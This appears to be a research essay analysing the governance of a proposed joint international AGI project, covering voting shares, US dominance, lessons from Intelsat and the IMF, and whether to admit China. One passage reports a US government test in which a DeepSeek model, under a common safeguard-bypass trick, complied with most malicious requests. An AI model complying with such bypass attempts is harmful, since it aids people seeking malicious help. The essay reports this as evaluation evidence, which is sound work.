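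He also saw no fair way to divide votes between large and small countries. In Forethought's design, for example, Americans make up about 45% of the combined population of the nine founding members, and New Zealanders less than 1%. Equal votes for citizens would leave New Zealand with almost no influence, while equal votes for countries would give each New Zealander more than 60 times the weight of an American. People accept being outvoted more easily when they feel they belong to the same political community as the majority. Dahl thought it might take generations to develop a political culture that could withstand these strains.

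Moravcsik replies that critics compare international organisations with an ideal that no country achieves. Real democracies leave many decisions to courts, central banks and technical agencies, partly because most citizens lack the time and the expertise to make them. He argues that the EU mostly does the kinds of work that national governments also shield from direct political control, and that it should get the benefit of the doubt if it does that work about as democratically as they do.

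This is a good defence of the EU, but most of it would not apply to an AGI project. Moravcsik emphasises how little power the EU has. When he wrote, its budget could not exceed about 1.3% of its members' GDP, it had fewer employees than a modest city, and it had no police or army. New laws needed between 70% and 100% of the weighted votes in its Council of Ministers. An AGI project might have more income than its members, a practically unlimited workforce, and the means to build weapons. Moravcsik also says Europeans pay little attention to the EU partly because national governments still handle the issues they care about most, such as health care, schools, policing and taxes. AGI could affect all of these.

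Moravcsik doubts that his favourable conclusion extends to every international organisation. It depends on the member states remaining influential, democratic and technically competent. A project with AGI could undermine their influence by becoming more powerful than they are, and their technical competence by employing most of the people who understood the technology.

*Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism*, by Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik (2009), argues that international bodies can improve democracy inside their member countries by resisting special interests, protecting individuals and minorities, and exposing governments to outside evidence and criticism. Citizens may lose some direct influence, but Keohane and colleagues think the gains can outweigh that loss.

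Their main example of resisting special interests is trade. American producers repeatedly persuaded Congress to protect them from imports, and tariffs reached a record high in 1930. From 1934, Congress let the president negotiate tariff cuts in return for cuts abroad, and international trade rules later reinforced the change. Similarly, an AI company with great influence in Washington might find it harder to win over Tokyo and Berlin as well.

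But that example also shows a danger, because it worked by moving power from the legislature to the executive. Keohane and colleagues think the executive was more likely to consider the whole country's interests, but many people who worry about AGI are afraid of the executive. An international body that strengthened presidents and prime ministers against their parliaments could be a good way to lower tariffs but a bad way to govern AGI.

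Gartzke and Naoi (2011), in *Multilateralism and Democracy*, dispute the example. The 1934 law was American, it allowed deals with only one country at a time, and Congress meant it to help exporters, who were also an organised interest. They also expect any group that can capture a national government to try to capture an international body. Their most serious objection is that the governments an international body is meant to restrain also appoint its board, so the board is unlikely to restrain them, while a board independent of those governments would answer to nobody.

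This dilemma is less severe for a joint AGI project when the member governments have different interests. Japan's representative would have no reason to restrain Japan's government but good reason to restrain the American one, and the American representative would have good reason to restrain Japan's. The dilemma becomes serious when the governments want the same thing. Nine governments could disagree about how to share the profits of AGI and still agree to use it to watch their own citizens. Grant and Keohane make a similar point about informal networks of officials, whose members can check each other if their interests differ but may otherwise collude against outsiders.

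Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik responded in *Constitutional Democracy and World Politics* that an international organisation's effect on democracy depends on the organisation, the issue and each country's existing institutions. That is reasonable, but it makes such organisations' successes in trade and human rights weak evidence about AGI. Keohane was also sceptical about global democracy. He argued, according to Kuyper and Dryzek, who disagree with him in *Real not Nominal Global Democracy*, that trying to build it without the necessary preconditions would produce only a hollow version. An elected assembly attached to an AGI project could be hollow in this way if it had no power over training or release.

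### Whose interests the checks protect

National checks are older than international ones, and police and officials have long experience enforcing them. But they would do little for a German harmed by an American AGI project. Grant and Keohane note that democratic governments are biased against non-citizens, and that the institutions that make a government responsive at home can worsen this bias. If American voters wanted their project to take business from German companies, a more democratic United States would try harder to do so.

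Outsiders have few ways to punish a powerful state. Grant and Keohane think the only external accountability such a state consistently faces comes from its peers and its reputation. France, Germany and Russia tried to deny the United States legitimacy before it invaded Iraq in 2003, but it invaded anyway. A joint project would give Germany a vote, a right to information and perhaps a kill switch. These powers are weaker than the rights an American has against the US government, but much better than having none.

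The nine founding members would still cover only a small part of humanity, about 9% compared with about 4% for the United States. Many philosophers hold that everyone significantly affected by a decision should have a say in it. Koenig-Archibugi observes in *How to diagnose democratic deficits in global politics* that a consistent reading of this principle seems to give virtually everyone in the world a say on every proposal, which makes it hard to use. That reading is fairly plausible for AGI, because a project that could transform the world economy would affect nearly everyone. A nine-member project would therefore fall almost as far short of the principle as an American one.

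A joint project has a clearer advantage if one member becomes a dictatorship. That country's leader might weaken its courts, legislature and press all at once, but the other members would keep theirs, and their representatives could still object.

The European Court of Human Rights shows what this can achieve and its limits. By 2009 it had issued more than 8,000 judgments and found for the person complaining in 80% of them, according to Keohane and colleagues. Some found that Russia had held people arbitrarily. But the court did not prevent Russia from becoming more authoritarian, and the Council of Europe expelled Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The other members kept their protection, but Russians could no longer bring complaints about new abuses. If a country left an AGI project in similar circumstances, its citizens would lose the other members' help when they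 most needed it.

### Do national and international checks add up?

Citizens would be safest if a joint project added international checks to the national ones they already have. National institutions can bind governments that act through international bodies. Danish ministers need the backing of a parliamentary committee before they negotiate important EU laws. In 1994 Germany's constitutional court ruled that the government needs parliament's approval to send armed forces abroad, even on NATO or UN missions. Under the same principle, the German government could need parliament's approval before it votes on a dangerous training run.

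Governments can also use international bodies to escape these controls. Cabrera (2007) describes how defenders of closed global trade negotiations between national executives argue that letting in members of parliament and others would encourage protectionism. Governments running an AGI project could make a stronger case for secrecy, because leaks might help thieves or rivals. They could also tell their parliaments that the board had made a decision and no single country could change it. Member countries usually give an international organisation immunity from their courts, so a citizen might be unable to sue the project at home.

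Something similar happened after the attacks of September 2001, when the UN Security Council required states to freeze the assets of people it linked to terrorism. A committee chose many of the names in private, and people were listed without a hearing first. This let governments punish people through the UN in ways their own courts would not normally have allowed. Keohane and colleagues report that the measures affected about 450 people and institutions in Europe, and criticise this as a case of an international body spreading undemocratic practices.

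The EU froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, in October 2001. In September 2008 its highest court ruled that European measures carrying out Security Council decisions must still respect fundamental rights. The national and international systems together eventually provided a check, but it took almost seven years, and Kadi stayed on the UN's list until 2012.

A joint project could therefore protect people less than a national one, even though it has more checks. Suppose, for illustration, that a country's own institutions would stop 60% of abuses and the other members would stop 40%. If the two worked independently, together they would stop 1 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 76%. But if secrecy and immunity cut the domestic figure to 30%, the total would fall to 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 58%, slightly less than the 60% that domestic institutions would have stopped alone. With these numbers, joining makes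 people safer only if domestic institutions would still stop more than a third of abuses, a little over half as many as before.

Members could use the treaty to protect the role of their parliaments and courts. It could require each representative to get a parliamentary committee's approval before voting on major decisions, give a few legislators in every country the same test results as the board, and limit the project's legal immunity when it harms people. Involving a committee in every country would slow decisions and make leaks more likely. These clauses would also tighten control over the governments negotiating the treaty, which gives those governments a reason to leave them out.

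## Would the strongest member control a joint project in practice?

MacAskill deliberately gives the United States most of the votes in the joint project he designed for Forethought. In the footnotes to *An international project to develop AGI*, Forethought's newsletter version of the proposal, he assumes that the United States would not accept less influence. Part of his pitch to Washington is that it would gain "a monopoly on the development of AGI which it largely controls". The other members would depend on a handful of rules to prevent the United States from gaining complete control.

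### Counting the votes

Votes in MacAskill's project follow ownership. The United States would own 52%, the eight other founders 15% between them, and countries in good standing (those that agree not to train frontier models) 10%. Later investors could buy the remaining 23% in stages.

The other owners would together hold at most 48% of the votes. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States would win every one of them even if all the other owners voted against it. Major decisions need two-thirds, so none could pass without the United States.

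The list of major decisions includes which company develops the AI, what limits to put on the values the company trains into it, when to deploy a model or release its weights, and any change to the treaty. But the list does not include the budget, the choice of director or the access each country's staff have to the models, so the United States could apparently settle all of these alone.

Major decisions would also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The United States would have to persuade five others, and any four founders could block a decision. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which MacAskill chose for their role in making chips, could therefore stop a major decision if they all opposed it. If the four English-speaking allies already supported the United States, it would need to win over only one of these four countries, perhaps with a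 trade deal.

The United States' voting power also depends on which shares carry votes. Companies may invest but not vote, so if they bought the whole 23%, the United States would have 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5%, just over two-thirds. The draft treaty does not make clear whether the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes. It ties votes to ownership and makes an exception only for companies, but it also lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members, and these countries need not be members.

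| Who buys the last 23% | Do countries in good standing vote? | US share of votes | Does the US have two-thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Yes | 52.0% | No |
| Countries | No | 57.8% | No |
| Companies | Yes | 67.5% | Yes |
| Companies | No | 77.6% | Yes |

The United States would probably start with at least two-thirds of the votes, because nobody would have bought the last 23% of the project yet. Its share would fall below two-thirds if other countries bought more than 1% of the project, or more than 11% if countries in good standing could not vote.

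Whenever the United States had two-thirds of the votes, only the six-founder rule would stop it from making major decisions alone. MacAskill's proposal includes that rule, but his draft treaty omits it and requires only two-thirds of the votes. The omission may be an accident, but it would let the United States rewrite the treaty by itself whenever it had that share.

By Caulier and Dumont's measure of voting power, that one-sentence rule raises the effective number of holders of power from 1 to about 7.5. With the rule, 93 combinations of founders could pass a major decision. The United States would be decisive in all of them, and each other founder would be decisive in 35.

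Some founders might not have a seat on the board, because only countries with more than 1% of the investment get one. MacAskill does not say how the eight smaller founders would divide their 15%. If they divided it by the size of their economies, New Zealand would have about 0.2% and the Netherlands slightly less than 1%. Neither would get a seat, even though the Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

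### Influence that needs no votes

Half of the project's computing would be in the United States. If the other eight founders shared the rest equally, each would have about 6%, so they could match the American half only if all eight acted together.

The contractors MacAskill suggests are all American companies or belong to one, although Google DeepMind is based in London. The US Commerce Department could order the project's contractor to cut off foreign nationals, as it ordered Anthropic to do in June 2026. The contractor would then have to disobey either its government or its customer. The other members could not replace the contractor without American votes.

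The contractor's engineers would also know more about the models than anyone else. A government that doubted a safety test would need its own experts who had worked closely with the same model. Members would probably rely on American intelligence to learn how close China was to AGI. If US officials said that China was three months away and the project had to skip some tests, South Korea might have no way to check.

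Finally, the United States could threaten to leave. It would take half the data centres and probably the contractor, whereas New Zealand's departure would hardly affect the project. The smaller founders' money would not give them much leverage either. Their 15% of a $1 trillion training run would be $150 billion, and others would pay the rest.

The other members' best leverage is the chip supply. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) points out that the United States depends on its allies more for AGI than it did for satellites, because nobody can yet replace ASML or the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. This leverage would shrink if the United States built its own chip industry or already had enough chips to develop AGI. MacAskill would also leave Taiwan out of the founding members to make it easier for China to join.

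### Intelsat under American management

Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which MacAskill based his design, began in August 1964 with similar rules. The United States was far ahead in communications satellites and could have built a global network alone. It chose a joint one mainly to gain a quick victory in the space race and influence in developing countries, but also to avoid a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T.

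Each member's share of the votes depended on its expected use of the satellite system, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. The UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists the United States with 61% of the votes, Britain with 8.4%, and France and West Germany with 6.1% each. Countries that joined later could have no more than 17% between them, so the American share could fall no lower than 50.6% (83% of 61%).

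For 14 kinds of decision, the United States also needed the support of members with 12.5% of the votes, which Britain and France together could provide. If 60 days passed without agreement on certain matters, including the first global satellites and the contracts for them, the requirement fell to 8.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia had exactly 8.5% between them, so with their support the United States could then decide these matters without the Europeans. It had insisted on including all three in the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe.

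The United States had further influence through the manager. The treaty gave this job to Comsat, a private American company that Congress had set up in 1962. Comsat also cast the American votes. As manager, it drew up the budgets, recommended which satellites to buy and selected the contractors. A committee of members had to approve any contract worth more than $500,000, but *An Historical Analysis of the Relationship Between Comsat and Intelsat* (Shifflet, 1985) found that the committee rarely overruled Comsat.

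According to Forethought, members made most decisions unanimously. This may be because they were satisfied or because they had given up arguing. One committee member told a reporter that contesting Comsat's position would be "pointless agitation" because Comsat had a veto.

Most of Intelsat's spending went to American companies. Foreign companies did none of the work on the first generation of satellites, 2.3% on the second and 4.6% on the third. Their share rose to 36% for the first four satellites of the fourth generation, then fell below 10% for the next set after Comsat and others complained about delays and technical problems. In 1967 a European industry group protested that Europe provided 28% of Intelsat's capital but received less than 4% of its spending.

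These figures do not prove favouritism, because the treaty told Comsat to buy the best equipment at the best price, and American companies had the best technology. But Comsat, itself an American company, judged which equipment was best, and US military export rules kept some of the technical information from the other members. As a result, European governments were helping to pay for an American lead that they hoped to reduce. The other members of an AGI project could easily do the same, since each contract given to an American company would teach it more about building AGI.

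### How the United States lost its majority

The 1964 treaty was temporary and required a conference on permanent arrangements, which opened in February 1969. The United States still had 53% of the votes. It wanted a single global system, and Comsat wanted to remain the manager.

Abbott Washburn, who led the American delegation at the end, described the Intelsat negotiations in *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (Seavey, 1985). Leonard Marks, the delegation's first leader, had hoped to finish in one meeting, but the talks took 27 months. France and Germany were developing their own satellite, and France had shown interest in joining a Soviet network. The State Department was more willing than Comsat to make concessions to keep Intelsat together, and in 1970 a compromise from Japan and Australia broke the deadlock.

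Under the new treaty, which took effect in February 1973, no board member could cast more than 40% of the votes. The United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) sets out two ways to pass an important decision. It needed the support of either four board members with two-thirds of the votes or all but three members, however many votes those three had. The United States alone could block the first route, but it needed three allies to block the second. Intelsat also took over management from Comsat after a transition that lasted until 1979.

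The United States kept its influence over Intelsat after losing its majority. The American companies Ford and Hughes built Intelsat's main satellites in the 1980s. *The Great Satellite Shootout*, by Cowhey and Aronson, describes how private companies, led by Orion, sought US permission from March 1983 to compete with Intelsat. The treaty let Intelsat's members object to rival systems, but their findings were only recommendations. Washburn said the United States could go ahead anyway, although it would be "thumbing its nose" at nearly every other country.

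President Reagan allowed competition with Intelsat in 1984. By 1997 the US government was pressing for Intelsat to be restructured, according to congressional testimony by Gleason, a Commerce Department official. In 2000 Congress passed a law that threatened to limit Intelsat's access to the American market unless it privatised, which it did in 2001. Forethought gives two broader reasons: competition had made Intelsat less useful to rich countries, and the end of the Cold War had made it less useful to the United States. Even so, the United States had a great deal of influence over how Intelsat ended, despite having lost control of its board.

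Intelsat is encouraging for MacAskill's proposal because its dominant member gave up its majority and its veto. But the reasons it did so might not apply to AGI. Washburn said that Comsat expected the American share to fall anyway, because other countries' use of the satellites was growing faster. Votes in MacAskill's project would follow ownership rather than use, so the American 52% would not shrink as other countries used more AI. The Europeans were also becoming able to build their own satellites, whereas members of the AGI project would promise not to train competing models.

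The United States may also have cared less about satellites by then. *Satellite communications*, a study of the years from 1961 to 1975, argues that governments could relax their restraints on the technology after 1971 because it had become less important politically. AGI, by contrast, might become more important every month. Forethought concedes that if American dominance grew over time, the United States might be less willing to give up later influence in exchange for early control.

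### The IMF in ordinary times and in a crisis

The United States has for decades held a veto over the biggest decisions at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble. These decisions, such as changing members' shares, need 85% of the votes, and the United States has about 16.5%. In December 2010 the members agreed to double the fund's permanent resources and give emerging economies a larger share. The US administration supported the reform, but it could not take effect until Congress approved it in December 2015.

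The World Bank, the IMF's sister organisation, faced the same problem as Intelsat when the American share of its votes fell below 20%. Amending the Bank's founding treaty required 80% of the votes at the time, so the United States was about to lose its veto. The members raised the threshold to 85%, which let the United States keep its veto.

The United States gets loans approved despite holding 16.5% of the votes, far less than the simple majority a loan needs, and its veto cannot explain this. In *Controlling Institutions* (2011), the political scientist Randall Stone explains such influence by arguing that international organisations have both formal and informal rules. The formal rules apply in ordinary times and give weaker members more influence than their power would suggest. In a crisis that affects its vital interests, the strongest member can use informal influence to override the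 formal rules, for example by dealing directly with the management.

The strong member can agree to generous voting rules because it expects to override them when the stakes are highest. The weaker members tolerate an occasional override because they benefit from the rules the rest of the time. They may stop cooperating or leave if overrides become too frequent, so the strong member has to save overrides for emergencies.

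The IMF's response to Mexico's financial crisis fits this account. On 1 February 1995, the fund approved a $17.8 billion loan at American urging. The loan was the largest in the fund's history at that point and almost seven times Mexico's quota, its financial stake in the fund. Several European governments objected that they had received very little notice, and their representatives abstained, but the loan went ahead.

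Stone also tested the idea statistically in *The Scope of IMF Conditionality* (2008), using data on the policy changes that the IMF demanded from borrowers between 1992 and 2002. American influence reduced these demands, but only for countries that were important to the United States and vulnerable enough to ask for its help. The IMF's staff had much more freedom in other cases.

*Politics and IMF Conditionality* (2015), by Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, tests for political influence in another way, by comparing the IMF loan conditions of countries on and off the UN Security Council. Ten countries at a time hold elected seats on the council for two years each and cannot serve consecutive terms, so the timing of a seat should have little to do with a country's need for a loan. Across 314 IMF loan programmes in 101 countries between 1992 and 2008, council members received about 30% fewer conditions.

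The obvious explanation is that the IMF's largest shareholders wanted those countries' votes at the UN. The study cannot separate American influence from that of the other large shareholders, and countries do not win council seats at random. But in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, Kuziemko and Werker (2006) found that American aid to a country rose by 59% when it joined the council, which suggests the United States was willing to pay for votes.

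It might do the same to win over five founders of an AGI project. This would not be entirely bad for the founders, because their votes would be worth buying only if they could affect decisions. But the founders might sell them for much less than a say over AGI is worth.

Stone's account is more worrying because an intelligence explosion would be the kind of emergency in which he expects the strongest member to override the rules. Even after five years of fair votes, the other members would not know whether the United States would follow the rules in that emergency. An IMF member that loses one argument can hope to win the next, but if the United States used its first override to take control of superintelligence, the other members might not get another chance.

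### Joining because staying out is worse

In *Ruling the World* (2000), Lloyd Gruber argues that a powerful state can sometimes go ahead without other countries and remove their option of keeping things as they were. Those countries may then join an organisation that leaves them worse off than before, because staying out would be worse still. This counts against a reply that supporters of a joint project might make, that countries would not join unless they expected some real influence.

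Suppose, using invented numbers, that Japan rates a world without any AGI project at 10, joining an American-led project at 6, and staying out of it at 2. Once the United States can build AGI alone, the first option disappears. Japan gains 4 by joining rather than staying out, but is still 4 worse off than it would be without any project.

One of Gruber's main cases is Mexico's decision to seek free trade with the United States. Its leaders had long opposed the idea. After the United States and Canada made a trade agreement, which took effect in 1989, Mexico risked losing investment to Canada, and in 1990 it asked for an agreement too. Intelsat's European founders were in a similar position. In the early 1960s they considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised their technology was not good enough and negotiated the best terms they could.

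MacAskill's case to other countries relies on the same pressure. He warns that without a joint project they could lose all control over AGI and, at worst, face "total disempowerment". Those that kept training frontier models without permission would also lose access to AI-related trade. Signing would therefore be evidence that they feared exclusion, not that they expected much influence.

Gruber's argument also suggests that weaker members could get better terms by improving their alternative to joining before they negotiate. MacAskill wants a group of democracies to form a coalition first and approach the United States together. They could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or start their own project. He thinks these threats need not be very credible because the coalition would not be asking for much. Under its terms, the United States "still controls the vast majority of what happens".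 But a coalition with only weak threats could not expect to get much more.

### Are weak limits better than none?

The best reply is that foreign governments would have no votes in a purely American project. Under MacAskill's proposal, four of them could stop the United States from changing the rules against making the AI loyal to one country or person. They would also have a legal right to object, and the United States would have to openly break a treaty to ignore them. That could matter to American judges, officials and engineers deciding whether to obey an order.

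Limits on the leading country can be useful even if they don't always work. Most people in the other countries would rather have limits with even a one in five chance of stopping an American president from misusing AGI than have none. MacAskill wants these countries to have enough influence to keep the leading country from sliding into dictatorship, though he doesn't promise them equality. A veto over a few crucial decisions might give them that influence.

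That comparison would be incomplete, however, if the members had to pay for their votes with something more valuable.

The Netherlands can threaten to withhold ASML's machines. If it promised to supply the project for ten years in return for less than 1% of the votes, it could end up with less influence over American AI than it has now. New Zealand has no such leverage, so almost any share of the votes would increase its influence. The smaller founders might therefore disagree about whether the same treaty was a good deal.

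### What would show that weaker members have leverage

The most convincing evidence that the United States would not control a joint project would be a case where it lost a decision it cared about, in an emergency, and obeyed. Intelsat is partial evidence, because the United States accepted terms in 1971 that it had opposed in 1969, but there was no emergency. An AGI emergency might come too late to be a useful test, so members would need to look for signs beforehand.

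One sign of American control would be that the other founders could not keep the project running without the United States. They could test this by operating its best model for a month in their own data centres, with their own staff and no help from the American contractor. If they succeeded, their threat to carry on alone would be believable. Kill switches would not be enough to support that threat, because they would only let the founders stop the project.

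The founders' leverage would also depend on the terms of the chip supply. They would keep some for as long as the project needed new chips by delivering equipment in instalments that they could suspend if the United States broke the rules. They would lose that leverage if they delivered everything in the first two years.

Members could also publish the two figures that embarrassed Intelsat, which are the share of the work that goes to companies outside the United States and the share of the contractor's recommendations that the board rejects. If foreign companies did 3% of the work on an AGI project and its board never rejected a recommendation, the project would closely resemble Intelsat in the 1960s, regardless of its treaty's rule about six founders out of nine.

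## What changes if authoritarian states share control?

All nine founders of MacAskill's proposed project are democracies. The draft treaty he wrote for Forethought would let China join later and buy shares, but this would give it little power. Even if China bought the whole 23% set aside for later investors and every country in good standing voted with it, together they would have only 33% of the votes. The founders would have 67%, just over the two-thirds needed for a major decision, so China could not block one that all the founders supported. To have a real share of control, China would have to be a founder or have a veto. MacAskill leaves China out of the founding group because he presumes the United States would not accept it as a founder.

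### The case for including China

Including China would do more to end the race than including any other country. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which argues that democracies must stay ahead in AI, describes China as the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly talented labs trying to build the most advanced AI. If China stayed outside the project, it could keep building its own AI, steal the project's models or sabotage its data centres. If it joined, foreign inspectors could check that Chinese labs had stopped building their own AI, and Chinese inspectors could check that nobody was preparing to use the project's AI against China.

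Weak safety practices in China strengthen this case. Only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations by 2025, according to Anthropic. In a US government test using a common trick for getting round safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic uses these figures to argue for keeping China behind in AI. The figures also support bringing Chinese developers under shared rules, if those developers would otherwise carry on alone.

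Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts but thinks they would go best if the United States were far ahead, ideally by 12 to 24 months. A lead that long would strengthen the United States' bargaining position, but it would also make China more afraid of being dominated, and MacAskill expects any weight theft or attacks to come from countries with that fear. Anthropic would also benefit commercially from the export controls it recommends, which would hold back its Chinese competitors.

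Another argument for including China is legitimacy. MacAskill admits that his founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", although he thinks a broader one may not be feasible. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in Shanghai in July that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). Adding China as a tenth member would raise the member states' share of the world's population from 9% to about 26%. But Chinese people cannot vote their government out, so it would represent them only weakly. India, Brazil and South Africa together have more people than China, and all three elect their governments, so legitimacy is a good reason to enlarge the project but a weaker reason to admit an authoritarian state.

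A Chinese veto could also stop the West from dominating everyone else. The United States could not use the project to disarm China or dictate its laws if every major decision needed China's consent. Other countries would get this protection only when it suited China. The Philippines, which has a long-running maritime dispute with China, might feel no safer.

### The Soviet veto in 1946

The Soviet Union rejected Bernard Baruch's plan for atomic energy partly because the plan let no country veto the punishment of violators. Baruch feared that a great power with a veto could break the agreement and block its own punishment. The Soviet Union expected to lose most votes in the UN of 1946, where the United States had far more friends, so without a veto it would have had to rely on its rivals' good faith. It proposed instead that countries ban and destroy atomic weapons first and work out the controls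 later.

At the end of December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the vote achieved nothing without Soviet consent. Even a compromise on the veto might not have saved the plan, because Stalin had ordered an urgent bomb programme in August 1945 and the United States would not give up its own bombs first.

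An AGI treaty could separate the two kinds of veto that became entangled in 1946 by giving each member a veto over new uses of the AI, to protect it from domination, but not over penalties for its own violations. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran limited vetoes in a similar way. After a complaint, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could veto their return. Russia and China agreed to this, but refused to accept that the sanctions were back in force after Britain, France and Germany triggered the mechanism in 2025.

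### What the other members would risk

Giving China a veto could cause deadlock, and the harm would depend on which decision was blocked. If each larger training run needed both American and Chinese approval, a disagreement would pause training, which many people worried about safety would welcome. But a disagreement would leave a dangerous model running if shutting it down needed both approvals. The treaty could let either country stop a run but require both to start one, although members might abandon that rule if an outside rival was catching up.

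Membership would also make espionage easier, while reducing the need for it. Chinese staff could learn how the project trained its models without copying any weights. But excluding a country does not reliably prevent theft. The Soviet Union was not part of the Manhattan Project, but it got details of the bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had arrived with the British team. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of already copying American models through distillation, using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect a model's answers and training their own models on them.

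China could also influence the AI's values, because any limits on those values would be a major decision under MacAskill's treaty. Since August 2023 China has required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that incites people to subvert the state. Its government might accept an AI that was neutral between countries but insist that it help the censors inside China. Other members could find this easy to concede, because it would not affect their own citizens.

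People living under the project's authoritarian members might have the most to lose. Anthropic argues that repression has always depended on human enforcers and that powerful AI could end this dependence. Enforcers sometimes refuse orders, and a government that no longer needed them would be much harder to overthrow. But China can build such AI without a joint project, so membership would make repression worse only to the extent that the project's AI was better than China's own or arrived sooner.

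### Votes, access and money

China could benefit from AGI without having a vote on it. Under MacAskill's treaty, China would not have to join the project. If it stopped training frontier models, it would get limited access, some of the profits, and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries in good standing would share 10% of the equity, with half of that divided equally and half by population. If every country outside the founding group qualified, China would get about 1%. On profits of $1 trillion a year, that would be $10 billion, or about $7 per person in China. This seems far too little to persuade a government to give up its own AGI. The sovereignty promise would be worth much more, but China would have no votes to enforce it with.

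Access and money can also help a government repress people. It could spend its share of the profits on police. If the government used the AI through the project's servers, the project could monitor its use and cut off its access, which would be impossible if the government had the weights. But the project would first have to recognise that a request was harmful.

Russia, China, Turkey and others have used Interpol, the international police organisation, to pursue critics abroad, although its constitution forbids it to take part in political matters. A member country can ask Interpol to issue a red notice, which is a request to police around the world to find someone and provisionally arrest them. Access to this system was enough for these states, so they did not need to control Interpol's decisions.

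Interpol adopted a policy in 2015 to protect refugees and later strengthened its checks on notices before publication. In 2017 it made the decisions of its complaints commission binding. These changes made abuse harder but did not stop it. In July 2021 Morocco arrested Idris Hasan, a Uyghur activist, on a red notice requested by China. Interpol cancelled the notice the next month, but Morocco held him for more than three years. An AGI project could likewise cut off a government that had used the project's AI to track down dissidents, but that would not free the dissidents it had already imprisoned.

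In 2018, China detained Interpol's sitting president, Meng Hongwei, who was also a Chinese vice-minister, and later jailed him for bribery. A Chinese official on the board of an AGI project would know that his government could do the same to him, so he would find it very hard to put the project's rules ahead of the government's orders.

### Do international organisations keep autocrats in power?

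The effect seems to depend on who the other members are. Jon Pevehouse found in *Democracy from Above* (2005) that countries were more likely to become democracies if they belonged to regional organisations with mostly democratic members. Maria Debre's *The Dark Side of Regionalism* (2021) found that authoritarian governments lasted longer when they belonged to regional organisations with more authoritarian members. Such organisations can give these governments money, recognition and sometimes soldiers. In March 2011, forces from the Gulf Cooperation Council, most of them Saudi, entered Bahrain while its monarchy was suppressing protests.

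Governments choose which organisations to join, so these findings may partly reflect the kinds of government that join each one. If membership does have these effects, China would be less worrying as the only authoritarian member of a joint project than as one of several that could support each other. An AGI project could also do far more for an authoritarian government than any regional organisation has.

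### The argument for a coalition of democracies

In his Forethought note on AGI and world government, MacAskill gives three reasons to prefer a coalition of democracies to global democratic control. The first is that the United States is unlikely to give up so much power, and pressing for global control could result in no joint project at all.

His second reason concerns moral diversity. Moving from one ruler to a coalition representing 100 million people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, whereas moving from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion multiplies it by only about ten. This reasoning treats each tenfold increase as equally valuable, so leaving out nine-tenths of humanity looks like a small loss. It does point to a real weakness in the case for China, though, because admitting China adds far less diversity than its population suggests if one man decides how it votes.

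The third reason, which MacAskill considers the most controversial, is that global democracy might increase the risk of authoritarianism. He cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of rule by the military or a strong leader. In the countries most likely to join an AGI project, the figure was 31%.

Pew Research Center, which published the survey, gives a median of 31% across all 24 countries in *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024). That is far below MacAskill's overall figure of 64% and the same as his figure for likely members. MacAskill probably weighted the results by population. With that weighting, India alone would account for about 35 of the 64 points, because it has about two-fifths of the 24 countries' combined population and 85% of Indians supported at least one of the two systems.

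That weighting makes sense for a world parliament in which every person's vote counts equally, but less sense for a project in which governments vote. The typical country in the survey was about as open to authoritarian rule as the United States (32%) and less open than the United Kingdom (37%), according to figures reported by The Independent.

Pew asked people separately about military rule and about a leader who could make decisions "without interference from parliament or the courts", in both cases for their own country. An Indian who wants a strong leader in Delhi may not want one in charge of the world's AI, especially a foreign one. Many people also like more than one system. According to Pew Research Center's *Representative Democracy Remains a Popular Ideal*, majorities in all 24 countries, including India, thought representative democracy was a good way to govern.

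Pew did not survey China or Russia, so its results provide little evidence about whether to admit either. If anything, they are evidence against admitting India and Indonesia, which hold competitive elections. How China is governed is much better evidence against giving it control than this survey is.

### Would a coalition stay democratic?

MacAskill uses a simple model to support his claim that a coalition of democracies is less likely to turn authoritarian than a single democracy. The model appears in the version of his note *Thoughts on AGI and world government* on the forum LessWrong. If each leader has a 20% chance of wanting authoritarian power, and n countries would have to cooperate to take over the project, the chance of a takeover is 0.2ⁿ. For four countries, this is 0.16%.

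This formula gives the chance that n particular leaders all want authoritarian power, but in a larger coalition, many different groups could form a majority. With nine equal members, the chance that five particular leaders all want such power is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, while the chance that any five or more do is about 2%. The coalition still looks much safer than one country, but by a factor of ten instead of several hundred.

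A lower risk for each member improves the result. If each of five equal members has an independent 10% chance of turning authoritarian, the chance that at least three do is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086, or about 0.9%.

The chance of an authoritarian majority depends heavily on whether the members' risks are independent. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a worldwide authoritarian trend, and each member's risk is 40% with the trend and 2.5% without it. The average risk is still 10%, but the chance of an authoritarian majority rises to about 6.4%. Democracies have failed in groups before, as many in Europe did between the world wars. Recent evidence is more mixed. Pew Research Center found that support for a strong leader had risen since 2017 in eight of 22 countries, spread over four continents, and fallen in four others.

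A coalition also does not reduce the risk for decisions that one member can pass alone, as the United States could with ordinary ones in MacAskill's design.

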